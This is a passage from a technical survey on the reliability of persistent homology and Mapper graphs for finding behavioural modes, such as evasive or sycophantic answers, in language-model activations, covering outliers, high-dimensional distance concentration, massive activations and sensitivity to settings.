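The line example shows the effect with *k* = 3. Without the outlier at 6, the two groups appear at a level of 0.82 and merge at 4.36, giving a bar of length 3.54. Adding the outlier lowers the merge level to 3.30 and shortens the bar by 30%, to 2.49, compared with a 50% reduction under the ordinary method. The outlier's own bar is only 0.04 long.

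Larger values of *k* give more protection. A bound in *Robust Topological Inference* implies that moving one data point by a distance *D* shifts the diagram by at most *D*/√*k*, which is a tenth of *D* when *k* = 100. But a real mode with fewer than *k* responses looks much like a scatter of outliers. If 20 of 4,096 responses are evasive and *k* = 50, at least 30 of the 50 activations nearest any location in the evasive group come from non-evasive responses, so the group shows up late or not at all.

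Newer methods define outliers differently. *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* (Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2022) divides the data into blocks and uses the median of the blocks' distance functions. It proves that the diagram still converges, at a rate that depends on the fraction of outliers. *A Robust Persistent Homology* (Mahato and Dhar, 2025) uses trimming to handle outliers both outside and inside the main cloud. Neither method can determine whether a small, unusual group of responses is noise or the behaviour the researcher hopes to find.

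Resistance to outliers also does not guarantee resistance to other noise. In simulations in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023), adding 100 or 200 outliers to low-dimensional data badly damaged detection with ordinary Euclidean distance but did not affect detection with distance-to-a-measure. Most of the methods compared worked with either outliers or high-dimensional noise, but not both. The best exception was effective resistance, which measures how well a network of nearest neighbours connects two points.

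### Stability, discrimination and meaning

Similar diagrams are no evidence that two modes are the same. The theorems limit how much a diagram can change but do not require it to change at all, so a method that gave every cloud the same diagram would satisfy all of these stability bounds. The two groups of three on a line and the five neighbours with one outlier have identical H0 diagrams, as do a cloud and a copy of it shifted by a constant vector.

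Different diagrams are more informative than similar ones. If the diagrams of an evasive cloud and a candid cloud are 3 apart, every way of pairing points between the clouds must change the distance between some two points by at least 3, so the two samples differ in shape. But a single outlier may be responsible, and only a significance test can indicate whether the difference would recur in new samples.

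A stable diagram does not guarantee stable groups. For example, three tight groups might lie in a row, with gaps of 8 and then 8.1 between them. Cutting the longest edge of the spanning tree separates the third group from the rest. If the third group moves 0.2 closer, the cut separates the first group instead, although the diagram has moved by only 0.1. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues observe something related for functions, where the paired birth and death values are stable but the locations responsible for them are not. This matters for discovering behavioural modes, which depends on knowing which responses belong together.

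The theorems deal only with distances or heights, not with behaviour. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues argue that a feature's importance largely coincides with its stability, since the amount of change needed to remove a feature measures its importance. By that standard, the gap between French and English prompts could be far more important than any gap between honest and flattering answers. In the raw activations of Jain and colleagues, switching persona barely changed the direction of the vector. A behavioural difference that small could easily end up among the short bars, which the theorems allow to vanish.

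Finally, the bounds are tight only when distances change little, and a new set of prompts, another layer or another model can change them a great deal. For example, the bars can grow along with the activation vectors from layer to layer, which is consistent with the theorem. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance can compare models whose activations have different numbers of coordinates, but the theory gives no reason to expect this distance to be small. The convergence theorem applies to fresh prompts from the same source, but not to prompts on new topics.

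Changing the metric can change the number of prominent features. In an example from *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020), Euclidean distance produced two prominent loops for data with only one. The Fermat distance, which shortens routes through dense regions, produced the correct diagram from the same points.

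## Can distances between activations be trusted in thousands of dimensions?

Random variation across thousands of coordinates can make all the distances in a cloud nearly equal. Two groups of activations may then show no visible gap in H0, even though a linear probe would separate them almost perfectly.

### Why distances become similar

Suppose a model has two modes and a researcher collects 1,000 activations from each. Every activation has 4,096 coordinates and is the sum of its mode's mean and independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The two means are 10 apart.

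For two activations from the same mode, the difference in each coordinate has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The squared differences add up to about 2 × 4,096 = 8,192, so the typical distance is √8,192, or about 90.5. Large differences in some coordinates offset small ones in others, so the distance varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. For two activations from different modes, the squared distance rises by 10² = 100, so the typical distance is √8,292, or about 91.1.

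H0 can't detect such a small difference. Of the million pairs with one activation in each mode, the closest pair is about 86 apart, while a typical activation is about 88 from its nearest neighbour. The modes therefore merge before most activations have connected to any other, so no long bar marks the gap.

A linear classifier needs only an activation's position along the line between the means. Noise in that direction still has a standard deviation of 1, and the midpoint is five standard deviations from each mean, so the best linear classifier errs about 3 times in 10 million. The direction is easy to estimate from labelled activations. The difference between the averages of 125 activations from each mode gives a classifier that errs about once in 20,000.

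Distances may be more reliable for real activations. These vary mainly because prompts differ in topic, wording and length, and this variation is probably not spread equally across all 4,096 directions. If it were spread across only 40, roughly the intrinsic dimension of activation clouds from many prompts, typical distances would be 8.9 within a mode and 13.4 between modes. That gap is several times the spread of the distances.

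### How noise hides a loop

*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) considers clouds with few points and many coordinates, where the true points differ in a fixed number of coordinates but independent noise affects all *d* of them. It proves that as *d* grows, the H0 diagram moves away from the true one by about √(2ν*d*)/2, where ν is the variance of the noise in each coordinate. (The paper's formula gives half this value because it measures scale by radius.) For ν = 1 and *d* = 4,096, the shift is about 45. The stability theorem still holds, since the noise has moved each point by about 64.

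Loop detection fails in another way. When all distances are similar, all edges appear at nearly the same scale, and triangles fill a loop soon after it forms. The true loop then lies near the diagonal of the persistence diagram, among the spurious ones.

Hiraoka and colleagues propose a remedy based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud varies most. They keep as many directions as the true data have and rescale the results, which stops the diagram from drifting off indefinitely. But they also prove that the compressed data come to resemble compressed pure noise, so the remedy restores a sensible scale but not necessarily the shape.

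*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* tests a less extreme case, with 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 and noise in up to 50 dimensions. The score is the gap between the longest and second-longest H1 bars, divided by the longest. With Euclidean distance in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero when the noise reached about 0.2 per coordinate. At that level, noise alone puts two points √(2 × 50) × 0.2 = 2 apart, which is the diameter of the circle.

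Two spectral distances, effective resistance and diffusion distance, still revealed the loop at a noise level of 0.25. Both rely on random walks through a graph of nearest neighbours, so a single stray edge has little effect. Neighbours can remain informative even when distances are similar. In the two-mode example, about nine in ten activations have their nearest neighbour in their own mode.

The spectral distances also scored higher than the other distances on six single-cell gene-activity datasets with up to 5,156 dimensions. Biologists already knew that these data contained loops, and the comparison used the best settings for each distance. On a torus, effective resistance outperformed Euclidean distance only when the points were dense. The tests covered loops and voids, not clusters, and none involved a language model.

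*Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) keeps the distances and changes the complex built from them. The new complex also fills closed paths of four edges, which noise creates in large numbers. The paper explains the advantage of this specifically for non-metric data, so that advantage may not hold for Euclidean distances between activations.

### When more coordinates help

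High dimension can make a shape easier to detect when many coordinates carry information about it, because the signal then grows along with the noise. *How high is 'high'?* (Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) studies data of this kind. If the two modes above differed by 1 in every coordinate, their means would be 64 apart, and typical distances would be 90.5 within a mode and 110.9 between modes. In a simulation with 1,000 points, a ring emerged as the number of coordinates rose from 3 to 8 to 20.

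The theory requires the points to vary in many directions. The total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction must be much larger than ln *n*, where *n* is the number of points. For 1,000 activations, ln *n* is about 6.9. If one direction held 90% of the variance, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the theory's guarantee would not apply.

The dispute is therefore about how a behavioural difference is distributed across coordinates. A strong difference across many coordinates should remain detectable in the distances, but a difference of fixed size becomes undetectable as unrelated variation accumulates.

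### Long vectors and very large coordinates

These noise models leave out some properties of activations. One is the growth in vector length that Gupta and Shenk measured, which occurs because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. If 32 layers each added an independent vector of length 1, the result would have a length of √32, or about 5.7. To have a comparable effect on a longer vector, a later layer must produce a larger output, which speeds up the growth. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the vectors in standard models grew up to 120 times as long as those in a design that controls for length.

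A few coordinates can also be far larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four early language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In the last layer of one, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate alone would give two otherwise unrelated tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Removing one coordinate left similarities that explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones. However, the models' predictions did not depend mainly on the coordinates that dominated similarity.

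A coordinate that is large but has the same value in every activation cancels out of Euclidean distance, which depends only on differences, but it still pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. A coordinate with very high variance can dominate both measures.

In newer models, the largest values occur at a few particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks add these values and late blocks cancel them.

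A token cloud can therefore contain one point far from all the others. If the first of 1,024 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as the rest, it contributes 99.9% of the total squared length, and the cloud is nearly one-dimensional. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that such a vector forces this compression, and they tested the explanation in LLaMA3 8B by blocking one early contribution to the first token. An entropy measure of how many directions the tokens occupy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. An analyst should check whether a result for a token cloud holds without the first token. Clouds of last-token activations mostly avoid the problem.

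### What each correction does to the shape

Cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, ignores vector length, so it can't distinguish modes that differ only in length. It also grows unevenly with angle. Doubling an angle from 30° to 60° raises the distance nearly fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.50. Using cosine distance instead of the angle therefore keeps the order in which features appear but changes the relative lengths of their bars.

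Cosine distance can create a loop that isn't in the original data. If points fill a disc around the origin, cosine distance ignores how far each one is from the centre, which has the same effect as moving them all onto the disc's edge. This may have happened in an example in *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026), which uses nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. Cosine distance gave one dominant loop, while Euclidean distance gave several loops of moderate persistence. Marchetti takes the dominant loop as evidence of a ring. But the data were centred on the origin, and two directions held about 94% of the variance, so a filled disc could have given much the same result.

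Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. It can also shrink the gap between modes. If the two modes in the worked example differ in just one coordinate, that coordinate has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so standardising reduces the gap between the means from 10 to about 2. The difference between typical distances within and between modes falls from 0.55 to about 0.02.

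Whitening goes further by rescaling the cloud to have the same variance in every direction. With 4,096 coordinates and no more than 4,097 activations, full whitening normally makes every pairwise distance exactly equal. Each point then has its own independent direction, and the cloud loses its original shape. To avoid this, an analyst must first reduce the number of dimensions or estimate the variances from a much larger sample.

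PCA can reveal a gap between modes or remove it. In the worked example, the difference between the modes is the largest source of variance, so PCA finds its direction almost exactly from the 2,000 unlabelled activations. Keeping one component leaves two clearly separated groups. Keeping 32 adds enough noise that the gap again doesn't show up in H0. In real activations, topic and language may account for more variance than behaviour, so keeping only a few components could remove the behavioural difference.

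*Topological Steering* (2026) reduces Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 activation coordinates to 32 components by default before computing persistent homology, and says this is to save computation. But the number of coordinates affects only the calculation of the distance table, so removing noise is a better reason for the reduction. Researchers should also check whether a result found with 32 components appears with other numbers of components.

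### Tree-like distances

Distances can also be tested for hierarchy. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives one sum for each split. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal. Half the difference between them, called δ, measures how far the distances depart from a tree. Dividing δ by the largest distance in the cloud removes the effect of scale.

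In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to token clouds from ten open models, using prompts from four benchmarks and 2,000 sets of four tokens per cloud. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they report median values of about 0.995 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layer. They interpret this drop as a move towards more tree-like structure.

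The formula in the paper cannot produce these values, so they must come from a different calculation. For a square with sides of length 1, the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is about 0.41, and dividing by the diagonal gives 0.29. This ratio cannot exceed 0.29 for Euclidean distances, or 0.5 for any distances that obey the triangle inequality.

The high values also occur in roughly the layers where the first token can have an extremely long vector. With the printed formula, such an outlier would increase the largest distance and push the result towards 0, not 1. Yang and colleagues' suggested explanation, that middle layers hold many competing kinds of structure, is therefore premature.

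Their comparisons between models may still reflect a real difference. On programming prompts, the last-layer median was 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for a version specialised in code. The difference persisted in a smaller test on code that the models generated, using cosine distance, vectors of equal length and centred vectors. But until the calculation is clear, it is hard to interpret this as a difference in hierarchy.

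### Are token spaces manifolds?

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point, as the surface of a sphere does. Many methods for high-dimensional data assume the points lie on or near a manifold.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this for the input embeddings of GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. An input embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before the first layer. For each token, the paper counted how many others lay within a radius *r*. On a smooth manifold of dimension *k*, this count grows roughly as *r*ᵏ, so a log-log plot of the count against *r* has a constant slope. A significant change in slope at a small enough radius is evidence against a manifold.

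The test rejected the manifold assumption at 33 to 68 tokens per model, or about one in a thousand. After correction for multiple tests, the smallest p-value in every model was below one in a million, so the strongest cases are unlikely to be due to chance. The rejected tokens were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. The test cannot distinguish a true irregularity, such as a sharp point, from very strong curvature. A token that passes may also still be irregular.

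Robinson and colleagues also prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions. But they measured the fixed table of input embeddings, not the activations that later layers compute from whole prompts. One could run the same test on a set of last-token activations.

These results make it risky to describe a whole point cloud by a single dimension. At small radii in Mistral7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated local dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more. The results do not invalidate persistent homology, because it does not need a manifold.

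## How does Mapper build its graph, and how much depends on the settings?

Each node in a Mapper graph is a definite set of points. If the points are activations, a researcher can read the responses in each node. This makes Mapper a more natural tool for discovering an unlabelled mode than a persistence diagram, which does not list the points behind each feature. However, a persistence diagram covers every distance scale, while a Mapper graph covers only one combination of settings, and different settings can turn the same activations into a ring, a chain or a scatter of separate pieces.

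### The four steps

*Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper as a partial clustering of the data, guided by one or more functions. With a single function, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a filter, which gives every point a number. For activations, this could be the first principal component, the length of the vector or the score of a linear probe.
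2. Cover the range of filter values with overlapping intervals. The points whose values fall in one interval form a slice.
3. Cluster the points of each slice separately, using their distances in the original space. Every cluster becomes a node.
4. Draw an edge between any two nodes that share a point.

Analysts usually set the cover by choosing the number of intervals *n* and the fraction *k* by which neighbours overlap. If the filter values span a range *R*, each interval has length *R* / (*n* − (*n* − 1)*k*). *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (Loughrey, Orr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four intervals on [0, 1] with 20% overlap, each of length 1/3.4, or 5/17. More overlap puts each point in more intervals. At 80%, a point in the middle of the range belongs to about five, so a branch of five nodes may contain only one small group of responses.

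Step 3 can use any clustering algorithm. The simplest is single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen linkage distance.

### Twelve points on a circle

The twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, used earlier to illustrate a loop in H1, can also show what each setting does. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, and the *x*-coordinates are 0, ±0.5, ±0.87 and ±1. In this example, the filter is *x*, the intervals are [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6] and [0.4, 1], and the linkage distance is 0.6.

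The left and right slices each contain five points in an unbroken arc, which form one cluster. The middle slice contains three points at the top of the circle and three at the bottom. These groups are 1.73 apart at their closest, so they form two clusters. Each cluster becomes a node, giving four in total. Two points have *x* = −0.5 and belong to both the left and the middle slice. One connects the left node to the top node, and the other connects it to the bottom node. The two points at *x* = 0.5 do the same for the right node, which completes a loop.

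Changing one or two settings at a time gives very different graphs from the same points:

| Filter | Intervals | Clustering | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6], [0.4, 1] | linkage at 0.6 | loop of four nodes |
| *x* | same | linkage at 1.8 | path of three nodes |
| *x* | same | linkage at 0.5 | twelve pieces |
| *x* | same | two clusters per slice | two separate paths of three nodes |
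| *x* | meeting at ±0.55, no overlap | linkage at 0.6 | four isolated nodes |
| *x* | [−1, −0.1], [−0.4, 0.4], [0.1, 1] | linkage at 0.6 | four isolated nodes |
| distance from the centre | one interval | linkage at 0.6 | one node |

At a linkage distance of 1.8, the top and bottom of the middle slice merge and the loop becomes a path. At 0.5, no two points are close enough to cluster, so each of the four points in the overlaps appears as a joined pair of nodes and the other eight as single nodes. Every linkage distance from 0.52 to 1.73 gives the loop.

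The row with two clusters per slice is included because analysts often fix the number of clusters instead of a distance. This forces the left and right arcs to split in two, although neither has a gap. Clusters in the same slice never share a point, so nothing connects the top half of the circle to the bottom half.

Intervals without overlap cannot share any points, so their nodes are always isolated. Widening the overlap does not always connect them. The intervals in the sixth row overlap by 0.3, compared with 0.2 in the first, but no point lies in the overlaps. The filter values of neighbouring points on the circle differ by as much as 0.5, so only an overlap at least that wide is certain to contain a point.

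These rows show that ordinary-looking settings can split a single ring of twelve points into two, four or twelve pieces, so the islands of a Mapper graph may not be separate behavioural modes. An easy check is to measure the shortest distance from an island's points to all the others. For the four isolated nodes it is 0.52, less than the linkage distance of 0.6, so the clustering rule would have joined them to their nearest neighbours if they had fallen in the same slice. The check does not help when the linkage distance is too small, as in the third row.

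### The Reeb graph and the choice of filter

Mapper approximates the Reeb graph, which depends on a continuous shape and a filter. Points of the shape with the same filter value form one or more connected pieces, and each piece becomes a single point in the Reeb graph. On a full circle with filter *x*, every value between −1 and 1 occurs once at the top and once at the bottom, and the two strands meet at the ends, so the Reeb graph is a loop. If the filter is instead the distance from the centre, its value is 1 everywhere on the circle, so the whole circle shrinks to one point. The one-node Mapper graph in the table is therefore correct for this filter, which cannot show the loop.

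For activations, the graph may depend mostly on the filter. In the previous section's example of two modes in 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 activations each, almost all distances lay within a few units of 91. A linkage distance of 80 would put every activation in its own cluster, and one of 95 would merge each slice into a single cluster. At 95, the graph would be a chain of slices and would contain little more information than a histogram of the filter values.

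Such a chain could still reveal the modes, because the first principal component separates them clearly in this example. With ten slices and 20% overlap, the chain would normally break in the middle, but a plain histogram of that component would show the same gap. If the filter were the score of a linear probe trained on labelled responses, the break would only repeat the distinction already in the labels. Mapper adds information when points with similar filter values fall into separate groups, as at the top and bottom of the circle. This requires the distances between points within a slice to be informative.

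### Ball Mapper

Ball Mapper, which Dłotko introduced in 2019, builds its graph without a filter. The analyst sets a radius and selects centres from the data until every point lies within that radius of a centre. Each centre's ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their balls share a data point.

The radius replaces the filter, the intervals and the linkage distance, but the graph also depends on which points become centres. On the circle with radius 0.6, each ball contains its centre and the two neighbours. If every second point is a centre, the graph is a ring of six nodes. If every third point is a centre, four balls cover all twelve points without sharing any, so the graph is four isolated nodes. Processing the same points in a different order can therefore produce isolated nodes instead of a ring.

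Dłotko proved a stability theorem for Ball Mapper, which Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) describe in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*. If every point in each of two clouds lies within δ of the other cloud, the theorem relates the features of one at radius ε to those of the other at radius 3ε + 2δ. Even without noise (δ = 0), the second radius is three times the first, so the graph could still change considerably between them. In the two-mode example, tripling the radius could easily take the graph from 2,000 isolated nodes to a single node.

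### Which features the cover preserves

*Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) determines which features of the Reeb graph appear in the Mapper graph. It considers one real-valued filter whose level sets change structure at only finitely many values. The cover must have no redundant intervals, which means at most two overlap at any value. The paper works with a continuous shape instead of a sample, so each slice splits into connected pieces without a clustering algorithm.

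Under these conditions, Mapper can lose branches and loops but cannot add them, and the position of the intervals determines which ones it loses. A variant called the MultiNerve Mapper draws one edge for each connected piece that two nodes share. It loses a loop exactly when a single interval contains the loop's whole range of filter values. The ordinary graph has at most one edge between two nodes, so it also loses a loop when two neighbouring intervals together cover that range.

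If only two intervals, [−1, 0.1] and [−0.1, 1], cover the circle, the two slices overlap at the top and at the bottom. The MultiNerve Mapper draws an edge for each overlap, and the two edges form a loop, while the ordinary graph has only one edge and no loop. Branches can also vanish if their range of filter values fits inside one interval, so a branch of evasive answers that covers a shorter range than an interval may never appear.

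The same rule determines how stable each feature is. Suppose that a loop covers the filter values from 0.10 to 0.95 and that one interval runs from 0 to 1. The MultiNerve Mapper does not show the loop, but changing the filter by just over 0.05 could make the loop appear by pushing its top past the end of the interval. For a loop between 0.4 and 0.6, the filter would have to change by more than 0.4. Carrière and Oudot turn this into a stability theorem by modifying the bottleneck distance to use a feature's distance from the boundary at which it would appear or vanish, rather than its distance from the diagonal. They prove similar guarantees for changes in the shape and in the cover.

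Their signature lists the branches and loops with their ranges of filter values, but not how these features fit together or how many points each contains. *Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs* (2025) accounts for the number of points by giving every point a weight. That weight goes to a node if the point belongs only to that node's cluster, and to an edge if two clusters share the point. In the four-node loop, the left and right nodes each have a weight of 3/12, while the top node, the bottom node and the four edges have 1/12 each. These weights would distinguish a branch of three responses from a branch of three hundred.

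### From a continuous shape to a sample

Real data are a finite sample, so Mapper uses clusters in place of connected pieces. In *Statistical Analysis and Parameter Selection for Mapper*, Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2018) found that, for points drawn at random from a manifold, the Mapper graph comes about as close to the Reeb graph as any method can. Their proof also gives a way to choose Mapper's settings.

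Their rule first estimates a linkage distance from how well random subsamples cover the full sample. It then makes the overlap between intervals at least as wide as the largest difference in filter value between any two points within that distance of each other. The first row of the circle table fails this condition because the overlap is 0.2 and the largest difference is 0.5. The loop appeared only because the points at ±0.5 happened to lie in the overlaps. The method also gives confidence regions for loops and branches, so an analyst can tell which might be due to sampling.

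The rule does not specify which filter to use, and its guarantee depends on the manifold assumption, which may not hold for activations. Even if the assumption holds, covering a high-dimensional shape takes many samples. With too few, the linkage distance must stay large and the intervals wide, so small features are lost from the graph.

According to Sen and colleagues, Brown and colleagues extended the convergence results to noisy samples in 2021. With high probability, the Mapper graph approximates the Reeb graph with an error that depends on the width of the intervals. Because the graph again converges to the Reeb graph of the chosen filter, more data cannot reveal a mode that the filter hides.

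Another approach is to follow the graph through a range of settings, as persistent homology does with distances. According to Sen and colleagues, Bungula and Darcy showed in 2024 that, for point clouds, varying one setting at a time can give unstable results, but varying the interval size and the clustering scale together gives provable bounds. Carrière and Oudot mention an earlier multiscale version of Mapper that is also stable, though they find it hard to relate to the ordinary graph. A researcher who wants to read the responses in a node still has to pick one graph.

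### Any graph can be a Mapper graph

*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2024) proves that an analyst with complete freedom over the settings can produce any graph from any data, provided the data have at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined. With 250 activations, for example, an analyst could produce any graph with up to 250 edges and no isolated nodes.

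To make Mapper produce a desired graph, one first assigns at least one data point to every edge and every isolated node. Each node then gets one slice, containing the points assigned to that node or to its edges, so two slices share a point exactly when an edge connects their nodes. With clustering switched off, each slice becomes a single node, and the Mapper graph is the desired graph regardless of the data points' positions.

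Alvarado and colleagues call this version "admittedly quite contrived" because the filter takes its values in the graph, so they give a second version with three numerical filters and convex slices. These filters can be continuous functions of the data. With suitable slices, the graph stays the same if new points are close enough to the old ones, so an engineered graph can pass a test that adds a little noise.

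In ordinary practice, the analyst has less freedom. With one filter and intervals that overlap only their neighbours, every edge connects adjacent slices, so the graph cannot contain even a triangle. The theorem means that a graph's shape is evidence about the data only if the reader knows how the analyst chose the settings. It does not imply that published graphs are arbitrary.

Many papers that use Mapper don't say which filter they chose. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm* (Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli, 2025) tabulates the filter and clustering method of each study it reviewed. The table lists no filter for roughly a third of the studies that used the standard algorithm, which means those papers don't explicitly state one. Principal component analysis is the most common filter among the rest.

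### Measuring instability

*A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) starts from a measure of instability for ordinary clustering. The measure compares clusterings of two independent samples of the same size. Each clustering is extended to all the points by giving each point the label of its nearest sampled point. The disagreement is the fraction of points whose labels differ after the clusters are renamed to match as closely as possible. If one clustering divides ten points five and five, and the other differs only in putting one point in the opposite cluster, the disagreement is 0.1. Instability is the average disagreement over many pairs of samples.

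Belchí and colleagues extend this to Mapper, where a point can belong to several clusters. Their measure doesn't assume that the data lie on a manifold, and it works with any cover, including one built without a filter. It also accounts for cluster size, unlike methods that only compare lists of loops and branches. But the theory assumes that the clustering problem has a single best solution. In their experiments, instability was relatively high where the graph's structure changed, for example when a node split. They recommend choosing settings at a local minimum of instability.

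A local minimum in instability only shows that new samples would give a similar graph. If the filter is distance from the centre, almost every large sample from a circle gives the same single node, so instability is close to zero even though the graph does not show the loop. An analyst could use instability to reject a graph of activations that changes with every new set of prompts, but not to choose between two stable filters.

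### Searching for a filter

When no filter is obvious, an analyst can try many and keep the one that gives the most interesting graph. Loughrey and colleagues automated this search using gene-expression data from 1,027 breast cancer patients. Their algorithm looks for a hotspot, a connected region of the graph where some outcome, in this case survival, is similar throughout but differs from the surrounding nodes.

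They first built a graph by hand, with the standard deviation of each patient's values as the filter, 25 intervals, 80% overlap and three clusters per slice. The graph had a high-survival region of two nodes containing only three patients. Carrière and Oudot's theorem doesn't apply with this much overlap, because it requires each value to fall in at most two intervals, and here most values fall in about five.

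Loughrey and colleagues then generated random filters, with 1,000 runs for each type. Every type produced at least one graph with a high-survival hotspot. The three hotspots they reported contained 51, 21 and 49 patients, but none of the three patients from the handmade graph. Which patients stand out therefore depends on the filter.

One success in 1,000 attempts is weak evidence, and Loughrey and colleagues name overfitting as a problem for future work. The same search on language-model activations, with a sycophancy score in place of survival, would probably find some region with a high proportion of sycophantic answers even if the model had no distinct sycophantic mode. The search would also depend on labels, because it uses the score to choose the filter.

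### When more slices create more loops

Sen and colleagues' framework evaluates Mapper on three axes: stability, cluster quality and how well the graph preserves the shape of the data. Their main test shape is a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) of about 2,100 points with a hole cut in it. With height as the filter, its Reeb graph has one loop.

| Number of intervals | Loops, ordinary Mapper | Loops, F-Mapper |
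|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

This doesn't contradict Carrière and Oudot's result that Mapper adds no loops, because their theorem concerns a continuous sheet. With 28 intervals, a slice has only about 75 points spread along the whole spiral, before counting the overlap. Chance gaps probably split a slice into several clusters, and neighbouring slices reconnect them, creating a small loop each time. Narrower intervals bring Mapper closer to the Reeb graph only if there are enough points to fill them.

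F-Mapper replaces the fixed intervals with fuzzy clusters of filter values. It produced fewer false loops, partly because it broke up the graph. The sheet is a single piece, but F-Mapper divided it into an average of 20.6 pieces, and into 39 at the setting of 28. Those extra pieces would mislead a researcher looking for modes more than extra loops would.

Ball Mapper produced between 339 and 482 loops on the Swiss roll, depending on the radius and the amount of noise, and 11,054 on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each described by 64 numbers. These figures count every independent closed path in the graph, including the outlines of triangles formed by three overlapping balls, whereas H1 does not count triangles that are filled in. Sen and colleagues interpret the loops in the digit data as thousands of empty pockets, but the count may mostly reflect how many balls overlap.

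### Conflicts between the three axes

Ball Mapper was the most stable method but also the furthest from the correct answer. Sen and colleagues resampled the Swiss roll 50 times and divided the standard deviation of the loop count by its mean. This ratio was 8.8% for Ball Mapper, 14.9% for ordinary Mapper and 37.1% for F-Mapper. They distinguish a graph that is unstable from one that is "stably wrong". Among the settings they tried for ordinary Mapper, 12 intervals with 70% overlap scored best for stability, but the resulting graph preserved neither the topology nor the shape of the roll.

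Cluster quality is no better as a guide. Sen and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, after assigning each point to its nearest node so that clusters did not overlap. All the methods tested scored close to zero on the Swiss roll, as they should, because a continuous sheet has no compact, separate clusters. A high score would suggest that the method had cut the sheet into fragments. Tuning Mapper for compact clusters therefore tends to produce disconnected pieces.

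A piece count close to the number of digits doesn't establish that each piece is roughly one digit. Ordinary Mapper produced twelve pieces on the digits data, but in the test of cluster quality, the agreement between its clusters and the true digits was only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In tests by Sen and colleagues, combining many Mapper graphs reduced fragmentation but added loops. The ensemble method builds graphs with a range of interval numbers and overlaps, keeps the ten with the best silhouette scores and merges similar nodes. On the Swiss roll, it produced a single piece at every resolution, where ordinary Mapper produced as many as nine, but it had about 27 loops instead of one. On a noisy circle, ordinary Mapper gave the same number of loops at every resolution, while the ensemble gave more than 40.

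Sen and colleagues conclude that no variant is best on all three axes. They recommend Ball Mapper for recovering the topology of manifolds, even though it produced hundreds of loops on a manifold that has one or two, depending on how one counts.

### A stability radius for fuzzy graphs

A second paper, *GK-Mapper* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026), calculates how far one setting can move before the graph changes. The method has no filter. A fuzzy clustering algorithm gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster, and a point's memberships add up to 1. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes get an edge if some point has a membership of at least *t* in both. A setting called the fuzzifier, *m*, controls how evenly the memberships spread. GK-Mapper allows elongated clusters, while the older method it modifies assumes round ones.

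The graph can change only when a membership crosses *t*. An analyst can therefore estimate how far *m* can move while the graph stays the same by dividing each membership's distance from *t* by the fastest rate at which that membership changes with *m*. The smallest result is a safe radius around the current value of *m*, provided the analyst measured the rates across that whole interval. If *t* = 0.25 and a membership of 0.26 changes by at most 0.5 per unit of *m*, the radius is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The guarantee does not cover changes to the threshold, the number of clusters or the sample.

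GK-Mapper had a larger radius than the older method on four of five datasets, although the paper's conclusion claims all five. On the fifth, a set of handwritten digits, GK-Mapper's radius was 0.0003 and the older method's was 0.0004. That difference means little, because the older method's graph had no edges on that dataset. Changing *m* by 0.10 altered 11 edges in GK-Mapper's graph, which started with 23.

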